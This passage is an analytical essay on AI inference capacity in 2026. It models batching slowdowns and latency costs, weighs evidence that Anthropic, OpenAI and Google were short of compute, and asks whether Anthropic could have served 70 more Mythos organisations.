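This has the same shape as the textbook formula, although there is no queue. A slower step keeps each request in the batch for longer, which makes the batch bigger and slows the step further. Memory limits the size of the batch, and therefore the slowdown. On Zhu's simulated large model, batching can slow a user by a factor of about 2.3 at most, at which point the memory is full and new requests have to wait.

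The table applies this to the example. Slowdowns are relative to serving 50 organisations. The last column uses Zhu's large model, with capacity set at the point where each user still gets 30 tokens per second.

| Organisations | Peak utilisation | Slowdown, 1 server | Slowdown, 10 servers | Slowdown, 100 servers | Writing speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 42 tokens/s |
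| 50, plus 70 half as heavy | 68% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 36 tokens/s |
| 100 equal | 80% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 34 tokens/s |
| 120 equal | 96% | 15 | 3.1 | 1.15 | 31 tokens/s |

In a large fleet, the expansion from 50 to 120 would reduce each user's writing speed by about a quarter and add little waiting. An analyst reading answers on a screen might hardly notice, but an agent that makes a thousand calls in a row would take noticeably longer to finish. Writing speed is the better warning sign because it falls steadily as the fleet fills, while waiting times in a large fleet look the same at 80% full as at 40%.

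The evidence for the batching formula is good at moderate load but limited near saturation. Ramani and Tantawi compared its predictions with 224 measurements of two small open models on an H100. The average error in the time between tokens was 5% for one model and 8% for the other, and the error in the wait for the first token was 14% and 16%. But they left out the runs closest to saturation, so the exact figures in the last row deserve little weight. They also warn that bursty traffic makes real waits longer than predicted, and that the gap grows as the fleet fills up.

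A second test compared two programs that chose the number of replicas as demand rose fourfold. The first used the paper's formula to meet targets for delay and missed a target in 7 of 127 checks. The second used only total output in tokens per second and missed in 27 of 128, though it also used fewer replicas. A lab that knows only how many tokens its fleet can produce may therefore believe it has spare capacity when its users are already waiting too long.

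Long documents and agent sessions make the averages even less reliable. Under the parameters that Ramani and Tantawi fitted for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a session with a 100,000-token history adds about 5.5 milliseconds to every step, over 70 times as much as a 1,000-token conversation. The fixed part of a step takes only 6.7 milliseconds, so one such session would nearly double the time per token for a user who previously had the replica to themselves. These figures extrapolate well beyond the lengths they tested, where prompts and answers each averaged at most 4,096 tokens.

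A lab can keep long requests from slowing its lighter users by sending those requests to separate replicas. Chen and colleagues model a fleet split this way, in which a chip has room for either 128 requests of up to 8,000 tokens or 16 of up to 64,000. A request just over the boundary therefore takes eight times as much capacity as one just under it. With a good boundary and software that shortens prompts close to it, the split fleet cost between 6% and 82% less than a uniform one, depending on the traffic. If the 70 newcomers mostly wanted to scan large codebases, separate replicas would keep the scans from slowing the analysts' short questions, but the lab would have to find enough chips for the scans.

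### What a promise of speed costs

The capacity in the example depends on guaranteeing every user 30 tokens per second. With that guarantee, a replica of Zhu's large model can generate at most 4,000 tokens per second in total, compared with about 5,610 if users accept slower answers.

Zhu uses the two figures to define a latency exchange rate, which is the number of patient tokens that one fast token displaces. All the requests in a batch move at the same speed, so a single fast user forces the whole batch to stay small. The most efficient arrangement is to keep fast and patient users on separate replicas. Let F be a replica's output when it serves fast users and S its output when it serves patient ones. A fast load of r tokens per second then takes up r ÷ F replicas, and if the lab has n replicas, the rest can produce

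S × (n − r ÷ F) = S × n − (S ÷ F) × r

patient tokens per second. Each fast token therefore costs S ÷ F patient ones. For the large model this is 5,610 ÷ 4,000, or 1.40. Zhu's small and medium models have rates of 1.24 and 1.51.

In the example, the lab can therefore fit in more organisations if the newcomers will wait. Suppose the first 50 keep their fast service and the other 70 run the same amount of work as jobs that can wait. The first group still occupies 40% of the replicas at peak, but the second needs only 40% instead of 56%, so the fleet is 80% full instead of 96%. The lab could lower the peak load further by running some of the second group's work at night.

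Promising a higher speed sharply reduces the number of organisations the fleet can serve. To guarantee 40 tokens per second on the same replica, the lab has to limit the batch to 50 requests, which halves the output to 2,000 tokens per second. The first 50 organisations would then fill 80% of the fleet at peak, and 120 would far exceed its capacity. If the government's agencies had expected about that speed, officials could have been right that the fleet had no room, and Anthropic could also have been right that it could serve 120 organisations acceptably at a lower speed.

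The exchange rates come from a simulated fleet with made-up models. Real rates will differ, but the direction should be the same for any model served in batches.

### When Mythos shares chips with other models

So far the example has given Mythos its own fleet, but labs usually serve several models. *PhOSv1* (Sun, Wei and Chen, 2026) explains why giving each model a fixed number of chips is wasteful. Demand for each model rises and falls, so one model's users may be queueing while another model's chips are idle. A lab can avoid this by unloading replicas of the less busy model and loading the busier one in their place.

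The busy model stays overloaded until the switch is complete. Zhu assumes that loading takes 30 seconds for a small model and five minutes for a large one. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, developed at Ant Group, that moves an idle model's weights from the accelerators into the server's ordinary memory. With this method, a large model spread over eight accelerators can free them in about one second and restart in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start from scratch.

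A lab can share much more capacity if its models restart quickly. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of traffic to rarely used models on 1,100 accelerators. With a restart of about five seconds, about 38% of the accelerators' time could have been used for other work. This is an upper limit, since it assumes, among other things, that other work is always ready to fill the gap. With a four-minute restart, less than 8% was available, because sharing most of the models' accelerators would have meant breaking promises to users. Sharing also makes some users of these models wait longer. In a four-hour test on one server, the slowest 1% of their requests waited 10 seconds or more for the first token.

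Models kept ready to wake take up memory that caches could otherwise use. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, 24 sleeping models occupied 27 GB of an accelerator's 80 GB. At about 1 GB per model, this is a serious problem for a cloud company that offers hundreds of models, but it would hardly affect a lab with a handful.

Zhu simulates reassigning accelerators during a surge, when the launch of a new model doubles demand for a large model on a fleet of 512 accelerators. A controller moves accelerators from a medium-sized model with little demand at that hour, raising the large model's share from 216 to 360. This leaves about 10 million tokens unserved during the surge, compared with 600 million under a fixed allocation of 224 accelerators. At the assumed switching overhead, moving replicas is worthwhile only for surges of at least an hour and a half. An expansion from 50 to 120 customers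 lasts much longer, so it would justify loading more replicas.

If the fleet is shared, the 120 organisations may be a small part of its load. Suppose the first 50 use 2% of the fleet's capacity at peak and everyone else uses 78%. Expanding to 120 organisations with equal usage raises the total from 80% to 82.8%, which hardly anyone notices. If the other customers already use 96%, the same expansion raises the total from 98% to 100.8%, and the fleet can no longer meet all the demand. The lab can protect the Mythos users by slowing service for customers of its other models or by taking chips from research.

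Sharing became easier in June, because Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says that separate AI systems detect misuse, so in principle one replica could answer requests for both, and the lab would not need to reload anything when Mythos demand rose. Anthropic has not said whether it does this, and it might keep the two apart for security. In April there was no public version, so any extra replicas of Mythos Preview had to run on chips that were new, idle or taken from other work.

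That partly supports Anthropic's position. A company with millions of customers could probably have found the chips for 70 more organisations if it was willing to inconvenience its existing customers. The officials' worry makes more sense if Mythos Preview could run only on certain chips, or if Anthropic had promised those chips to someone else.

### What a smaller allowance does to the work

The lab could admit the newcomers and give each customer less, instead of letting everyone slow down. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested how this affects the results. They gave AI agents 40 software problems with a ceiling of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens per attempt, counting each piece of new text once. Each of two models tried each problem three times, for 240 attempts per combination of method and ceiling. Automated tests checked whether each repair worked.

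In the first set of runs, some agents started on the problem directly, while others first explored the code and wrote a plan without seeing a description of the problem. In the second set, the planners saw the description but could only read files.

| Method | Solved with 12,000 tokens | Solved with 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First set: direct | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| First set: planning without the description | 36.2% | 51.2% |
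| Second set: direct | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| Second set: planning with the description | 45.6% | 82.5% |

Agents that worked directly gained nothing from the higher token limit, because they seldom came near the lower one of 12,000 tokens. The lower limit badly hurt agents that planned first. In the first set, 46.2% of them hit it, while only 0.8% hit the higher one. They had spent around half of their tokens on the plan and often ran out during the repair. When they had a good plan and enough tokens to carry it out, they did better than all the other agents.

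So halving everyone's allowance would affect some customers more than others. A customer with short, simple tasks might never notice, while one with a careful multi-stage process might see its success rate fall from 82.5% to 45.6%. Vulnerability research with Mythos is probably closer to the multi-stage case, because it involves exploring a codebase before testing a suspected flaw.

The total number of problems solved can still rise when each customer's results get worse. One informed planner with 24,000 tokens solves 0.83 problems on average, while two with 12,000 each solve 0.91 between them. A lab that cared only about the number of flaws found might therefore choose to serve more customers with smaller allowances. The comparison is rough because the agents did not always use their full allowance, and it ignores the effort people waste on failed attempts.

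There are other reasons for caution. Zhang and colleagues tested the two ceilings in separate sets of runs, so changes in the models between sets could explain part of the difference, though the steady results for direct work in the first set make this less likely. The second set also missed the completeness standard they had chosen in advance, by one failed run out of 1,200. Of the 40 problems, 35 came from one project, the web framework Django.

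More basically, the experiment capped tokens per task, whereas a typical rate limit caps tokens per minute. An agent that reaches a rate limit can wait and carry on, so it can still finish the task, only later. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a customer has a fixed monthly budget or must deal with an incident before the evening.

### When breadth costs quality

Going from 50 organisations to 120 of the same size raises demand 2.4-fold. A dedicated fleet with a utilisation ceiling of 80% can absorb that increase only if the first 50 use no more than a third of capacity at peak. If they use more than about 42%, peak demand from all 120 would exceed the fleet's full capacity, and it could not serve them at the promised speed. If each newcomer uses half as much as an existing organisation, the first 50 could use up to 47% and the fleet would still stay under the ceiling.

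The officials' fear was therefore reasonable if Mythos had its own chips and the first 50 organisations kept them more than about a third full at peak. It was much less reasonable if Anthropic could add replicas from a larger fleet, or if the new organisations would run their scans overnight at lower speed. It is hard to say which was closer to the truth in April, but I lean towards thinking Anthropic could have made room, because 70 organisations are few compared with the rest of its business.

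The programme's expansion in June, from about 50 organisations to about 200, is consistent with this. If every organisation used Mythos equally and the fleet stayed fixed, the first 50 could have used at most 20% of capacity at peak for all 200 to fit under the same 80% ceiling. Either the fleet was mostly unused in April, or Anthropic could give Mythos more chips within a few months, or the newcomers were much lighter users than the first 50.

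## Whether the labs were short of capacity in 2026

Anthropic seems to have had very little spare capacity outside Mythos in April 2026. With more, it could have admitted 70 more organisations to Mythos without anyone noticing. By the company's own account, demand exceeded its chip capacity in the first months of the year, making service less reliable for subscribers. OpenAI was also short of capacity, though the effects were less visible to its customers. The evidence for the autumn is more mixed, and hardly any of the evidence from either period is about Mythos itself.

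A lab is short of serving capacity when, at its current prices, peak demand exceeds what its hardware can serve at the promised speed. Peak utilisation would show this directly, but labs generally don't publish it. Outsiders have to infer shortages from outages, usage limits, executives' remarks and chip prices, all of which can have other causes.

### Outages

The Claude API, which connects other companies' software to Anthropic's models, was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime that established cloud providers typically manage. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept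 going down.

Uptime figures don't show why a service failed. A software fault can take down a service even when half its servers are idle, and a service usually still counts as up when overload makes it answer slowly or refuse requests above a rate limit. The timing of the outages does suggest overload, since they became more frequent from mid-February and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion between February and April.

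Anthropic's own account is better evidence about the cause. On 20 April, when it announced a deal for more chips from Amazon, the company wrote that growth at this pace places "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure". It said that consumer growth in particular had hurt reliability and performance for users on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours. Anthropic had little reason to invent this problem, although admitting it sounds better when the same announcement includes a remedy.

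Some of the problems users complained about that spring were not caused by a shortage of chips. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three bugs that had affected Claude Code since 4 March and degraded its performance for several weeks. The company's internal tests had missed them, and when users first complained, it said it could not reproduce the problem. *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (Axios, 2026) lists the suspected decline in Opus 4.6 separately from the "capacity crunch" of tighter limits and outages, which seems right. One complaint is harder to classify, because Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that a default setting for how the model thinks had been lowered. Less thinking uses fewer tokens, so the change would have saved capacity whether or not that was the purpose.

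### Usage limits and cancelled products

In late March Anthropic told subscribers that, because of growing demand, they would use up their five-hour session limits much faster during peak hours. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) notes that the change came days after a promotion that doubled the allowance outside those hours. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* gives the peak as 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon. Some of the heaviest users posted screenshots showing they had reached a five-hour limit in 20 minutes.

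Usage limits on subscriptions are weak evidence of a shortage by themselves. Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same flat monthly fee. Even a provider with spare chips would have to cap its heaviest subscribers or lose money on them. This could also explain why Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

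Anthropic tightened its limits on weekday mornings and, for a while, gave away extra use at other times. A cap meant only to control costs would not need to change with the time of day. A company varies its limits this way when its fleet is full at the peak and partly empty the rest of the day. The March change is therefore much better evidence of a capacity shortage than the complaints about it, which would have looked similar if Anthropic had only been controlling costs.

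Other companies were rationing too. GitHub, whose Copilot service helps programmers write code, announced new limits on 10 April and blamed rapid growth, high concurrency and intensive usage. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that GitHub also stopped accepting new Copilot sign-ups that month. Turning away new customers is more drastic than capping existing ones, but Heim's point still applies, because a company that loses money on heavy flat-rate users may want fewer of them however many chips it has.

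OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, on 26 April and end developer access in September. The Decoder reports that it did so partly to move compute to coding and business products. Compute may not have been the main reason, since a company might close a disappointing product for ordinary commercial reasons and then mention the chips it saved. Sora is most useful as evidence of how a shortage looks from outside when a lab responds by closing a product. Users of OpenAI's coding tools may have noticed nothing, and the whole loss fell on people who made videos.

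OpenAI also began charging businesses for its Codex coding agent by the token instead of by the message, and adjusted its Plus subscription to favour many short sessions over a few intensive ones. But when Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. OpenAI either had spare capacity or was willing to take it from other uses to win customers from Anthropic.

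### What executives said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and got 80-fold growth instead. VentureBeat quotes him as saying "that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute."

The 80-fold figure is easy to misread, and some headlines did misread it. It is an annual rate: the growth Anthropic would have had if the pace of the first quarter had lasted all year. Over a single quarter, the growth is the fourth root of 80, or about threefold. That fits the revenue figures, which rose from an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The planned tenfold growth comes to about 1.8-fold per quarter. So if growth was steady and the plan was too, demand at the end of March was

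3.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.7

times what Anthropic had prepared for. Put another way, the company reached in three months a size it had expected to reach in nearly six. Chips ordered for the original schedule would have arrived almost three months late.

This calculation is rough, because revenue can grow faster or slower than the computing work behind it and a sensible company orders some spare capacity. But it shows how a forecast that sounds absurdly ambitious could still leave a lab with far too little capacity. The explanation is also flattering, since a chief executive would rather blame outages on popularity than on poor engineering. However, Amodei was confirming a shortage that Anthropic had reason to play down with business customers, and the limits and the 20 April statement are consistent with his explanation.

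OpenAI had made much the same criticism a few weeks earlier, claiming that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute", according to GeekWire. A competitor's opinion is weak evidence on its own, but Heim, who has no product to sell, also thinks OpenAI has more compute.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute the company could use soon, and that it was shelving projects for lack of resources. The number of tokens passing through OpenAI's API had risen from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. Friar was describing the whole company, including research, so her remarks can't show how close OpenAI came to running out of capacity to serve customers.

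### The price of chips

Rental prices for AI chips suggest that many buyers besides Anthropic were looking for capacity. If Anthropic alone had planned badly, it could have rented what it lacked at the usual price. The price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its latest generation, rose 48% in about two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to Ornn Compute Price Index figures that The Decoder reported in April. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out AI chips, had raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025 and begun to require smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones.

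A price like this is good evidence about the market but poor evidence about any one lab, because it is what the last buyers paid for chips that nobody had reserved. Large labs get most of their capacity under long contracts, so a lab could have had plenty of capacity while the rental price rose by half, or been badly overloaded while it fell. The increase does show that a lab short of capacity in April could not expect to fix the problem cheaply.

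### Relief in May

On the day Amodei spoke, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size as more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, all available within the month. The announcement also loosened the limits:

- Claude Code's five-hour limits doubled on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on Enterprise plans sold by the seat.
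- The peak-hour reduction on Claude Code ended for Pro and Max subscribers.
- API limits for the Opus models rose considerably.

Anthropic relaxed its limits as soon as it had secured more chips, which is the closest thing in the record to an experiment. If it had tightened them only to stop subscribers from costing more than they paid, a new data centre would have been no reason to relax them, because those subscribers would cost just as much to serve. The API change is even harder to explain without a shortage, since API customers pay for every token and heavy use brings in more money.

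However, the higher limits took effect on the day of the announcement, whereas the SpaceX chips were due over the following weeks. Anthropic also credited its other recent compute deals, and Amazon was due to deliver a significant number of its Trainium2 chips that quarter. Some of the extra capacity may therefore have already existed by early May. Or Anthropic may have been willing to run its existing chips close to full capacity for a few weeks, knowing that more were coming.

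The shortage in spring 2026 occurred at the busiest hours, and Anthropic was able to drop its peak-hour limit on Claude Code within about six weeks of imposing it.

### Strain again in the autumn

The relief did not end usage limits. In late August OpenAI restored a five-hour cap on ChatGPT Plus users of Codex and its Work product that it had removed earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). That site collects complaints about AI, and the users it quotes were at least as annoyed by the unpredictability of the limits as by their size. The cap's return within a few months suggests that OpenAI had spare capacity only temporarily, but the company may also have found that some subscribers were costing it too much. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports similar complaints from Plus subscribers.

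The best later evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity is that it paid a premium for a large amount of short-term compute, which a company with idle chips would be unlikely to do. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the November version of the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic reported taking delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. That sum was equal to about half of its total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and that it buys short-term compute in periods of high demand.

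The purchases also mean that Anthropic could get more capacity if it paid enough. Doing so may have lowered its profits while giving customers a service they found adequate. Compute spending rose 77% in the quarter while revenue rose 47%, so not all of the new chips produced sales right away. Higher prices per chip-hour explain part of the gap, and research may explain another part, since it uses the same chips but brings in no revenue at first.

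Weaker demand could also explain some of the slower growth that quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the products, arguing that people disliked several of the Opus models, data-retention rules made Fable less attractive, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, at least some of the growth Anthropic lost in the summer was business it had the capacity to serve. Both explanations can be true of the same quarter, since some customers could face queues on weekday mornings while others left for a better model.

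In October several outlets, including dpa-AFX in *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report, traces the claim to a leaked prospectus that reached the Wall Street Journal.

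The public version, which came out a few days later, is more cautious in the passages that Forlini (2026) quotes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The market for compute is "intensely competitive", and the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies use the risk section of a prospectus to list things that might go wrong, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. These passages show that Anthropic depends on its rivals for chips, but they are weak evidence that the rivals were already holding chips back.

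### The November survey

The most recent comparison of the three big labs is a customer survey, the AI Tools Pulse, by the research firm Futurum. The industry analyst Nick Patience published results from it on 19 November. Among companies using Claude, 62% had seen work slowed or blocked in the previous 30 days by "rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances", compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

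That wording covers both capacity shortages and plan limits. Suppose one company's agents stop at ten in the morning because Anthropic has no capacity for them, while another company uses up the cheapest plan by the 20th of the month. Both would answer yes, but only the first has met a shortage. The survey also counts a company that lost ten minutes once the same as one that lost time every day.

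Differences in how people use the products could account for some of the gap. Claude has been popular with programmers, and a coding agent reaches a limit far sooner than someone asking for help with an email. Companies using Gemini lightly might report few problems even if Google's servers were as heavily used as Anthropic's.

Patience gives the percentages but not the number of companies surveyed. Even with separate random samples of only 50 companies per product, a 25-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT would be unlikely to arise by chance. For the 5-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini to be as unlikely, the samples would need about 700 companies each. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that Claude's customers ran into limits more often, but it does very little to show that Google's customers were better off than OpenAI's. Without an earlier round for comparison, it also can't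 show whether matters had improved since April.

Demand was still growing in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that traffic on its marketplace, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, or about 46-fold. Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November, compared with 19% a year before. Many of those tokens are cached text that agents resend, so the load on chips grew less than the token count, but chips still processed all of them. Capacity grew enormously during 2026, and any shortages arose because demand grew even faster.

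### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of strain up to April 2026 | Frequent outages; tighter limits at peak hours | Sora closing; projects shelved; new limits on long sessions | Limits on free use of Gemini 3 (November 2025) |
| Signs of relief | Claude Code limits doubled in May | Promise to double limits in spring; five-hour cap removed in summer | None reported |
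| Signs of later strain | $5.0 billion of costlier short-term compute, July to September | Five-hour cap restored in August | None reported |
| Companies slowed or blocked, November | 62% | 37% | 32% |

Anthropic's shortage is the best documented, since the company admitted it, restricted use at particular hours of the day and eased the restrictions once it had more chips. OpenAI was also short of capacity, but because it had more compute to begin with, it gave up a product and some projects before its coding customers felt much effect. This difference doesn't prove that either company was closer to full capacity, because customers notice a shortage less when a lab cuts back on research instead of limiting their use.

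The evidence of a shortage is weakest for Google. Its one clear limit in this record applied to free users after a surge of interest in a new model, and almost any company would limit free users first. However, Google supplies Anthropic with chips, so a shortage at Google could first appear as trouble for Anthropic, which is the risk the prospectus warns about.

### Mythos and the rest of the fleet

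Nearly all of this evidence concerns subscriptions, Claude Code and the ordinary API. None of it describes outages, new limits or slow responses on Mythos, which only about 50 organisations were using in April. A company can be short of capacity without the shortage affecting every product. OpenAI's shortage, for example, did not affect its coding customers after Sora.

Anthropic did connect Mythos with scarce compute in one document, a draft blog post that it accidentally made public shortly before the launch. In the draft, as quoted by The Information, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic later attributed the limits on access to the danger of misuse, but at least in this draft, the cost of running the model was also a reason to hold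 it back from the public.

But the draft concerns a release to everyone, and a model can be far too expensive for millions of people and still be affordable for 120 organisations. Revenue gives a rough idea of the share of capacity involved. Anthropic's annualised revenue in April was about $30 billion, so for the 70 proposed organisations to make up even 5% of it, they would have had to spend an average of $21 million a year each. Some large companies might spend that much, but hardly all 70 would. If Anthropic sold Mythos below cost, the organisations' share of its chips would be larger than their share of its revenue, but probably still small.

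In the spring, Anthropic's total demand was tripling every quarter, or growing by 5% about every four days. Seventy heavy new customers would have brought that growth forward by less than a week. This gives some support to Anthropic's side of the argument, but it is less reassuring for ordinary subscribers, whose service was already suffering from this kind of growth.

Anthropic also had chips it could have moved from R&D to serving customers. Less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers, according to an estimate in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A source told Axios that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, so it may already have been moving some training to times when customer demand was lower.

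Officials could fairly have replied that business customers were affected too. Anthropic's statement of 20 April named consumer and Team plans, but the poor uptime figure was for the API, and Retool left because of it. If the NSA reached Mythos through the same systems, an outage there would have stopped its work even if every Mythos chip was idle. That risk is a stronger reason to ask Anthropic for a separate, more reliable service than to refuse 70 other customers, since most of the load causing the reliability problems came from elsewhere.

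The claim that "Compute is not a constraint" was wrong about Anthropic as a whole. The company had written about the strain on its infrastructure less than two weeks earlier, and its chief executive spoke of "difficulties with compute" a week later. But the claim was probably right as a reply to a question about adding 70 organisations to Mythos, provided that Anthropic was willing to make other users wait. The officials were right that Anthropic was short of compute, but they seem to have inferred too much from it. They assumed that the shortage would affect government users, when a company would more likely limit its $20 subscribers first.

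The officials also relied on the contracts Anthropic had announced by then, which they reportedly thought would take time to help. That was true of the Google and Broadcom deal, whose capacity starts to arrive only in 2027. The SpaceX deal became public a week after the White House objection, with chips due the same month. Anthropic was presumably negotiating that deal when the spokesperson answered, and may have been counting on capacity that officials couldn't have known about.

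## Whether the shortage is a physical limit or the labs' own choice

A lab can serve customers only with chips that are already installed and powered. It decides how many to order months or years ahead, and it decides from day to day how many to use for research instead. For Anthropic in 2026, these two decisions explain the shortage better than the world's supply of chips does. Ordering too few chips may still have been reasonable, because ordering enough for the best case could have bankrupted the company in a worse one.

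### How far the world's chips were the limit

Chip factories, memory plants and power supplies take years to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

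By the same estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the computing capacity that was running. Adding the frontier labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The rest did other work, such as choosing posts for social media feeds or running smaller companies' models. A lab that wanted more chips quickly therefore had to outbid other users, which is expensive but much faster than waiting for factories to produce more. Anthropic did this in its SpaceX deal, renting Colossus 1, which was already running for xAI. Colossus 1 was equal to about 300,000 H100s, making it up to 30% as large as all the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

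This option shrinks as the labs grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as factories can expand the world's supply. A physical limit would therefore explain a shortage around 2030 better than it explains the one in April 2026.

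Anthropic had also bought less compute than its main rival. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, so David Sacks was probably right that Anthropic had less compute than at least one competitor. By the autumn of 2026, lack of money was no longer a good reason for buying less. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to labs' growth. Raising that much would have been harder in 2025, when Anthropic would have had to order extra compute to have it by April.

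### What Anthropic spends and what it has only ordered

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus of 26 October, and its amendment a week later. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing estimates that less than a third of this went to serving customers, and other readings of the filing agree. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also gets 27%, but as an upper limit on the share for paying customers.

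The other 73% included research, the company's own use of its models, and the cost of serving free users, who also take up serving capacity. These percentages are shares of money, which may differ from shares of chips.

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute in the third quarter, against revenue of $16.956 billion, according to the amendment's figures in Cape Fear Advisors. Compute took 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports the same change as a fall in revenue per dollar of compute, from just over $2 to $1.72. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less for the same revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that part of the difference was the premium Anthropic paid for compute at short notice,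 which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

Anthropic's contracts are much bigger than its fleet. The October filing listed $542 billion to $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure spending by Forlini's count, while Kahn's total, which includes deals to lease chips, comes to as much as $750 billion. The amendment gives $895.4 billion for commitments of every kind, most of them for compute and infrastructure. Customers will have to wait for most of what this buys:

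| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments expected by September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 8% |
| Payments due before the end of 2030 | about $448 billion | 50% |
| Conditional or terminable | $213.8 billion | 24% |

The rows overlap because some of the conditional money falls due before 2030. The figure for 2030 comes from Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, and the other two come from Cape Fear Advisors, who quote the amendment. The amendment describes the $213.8 billion as subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions". Under a contract of this kind, the buyer may never receive any chips if, for example, the supplier can't raise the money or get a permit. One company, Lambda, still has to secure the lease on a building, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if it fails. Another, Nscale, has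 promised only its "best efforts" to find financing.

Firm contracts can also cover capacity that nobody has built yet. Forlini estimates that $125 billion to $150 billion of the October total is for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031. A lab can also lose capacity that is already running. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, these agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the third quarter.

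### Why labs order too little

Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before it uses the chips, and it owes much of the money whether or not customers come. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' contracts for future service were worth about $10.8 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic had promised its suppliers.

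To see why this leads to shortages, suppose a lab must order next year's capacity now. Each unit costs $1 billion and brings in $2 billion if customers use it, a ratio close to that of Anthropic's revenue to its total compute spending in the second quarter. The lab thinks demand is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 units.

| Units ordered | Profit if demand is 5 | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 20 | Average profit |
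|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5bn | $5bn | $5bn | $5.0bn |
| 10 | $0 | $10bn | $10bn | $6.7bn |
| 20 | –$10bn | $0 | $20bn | $3.3bn |

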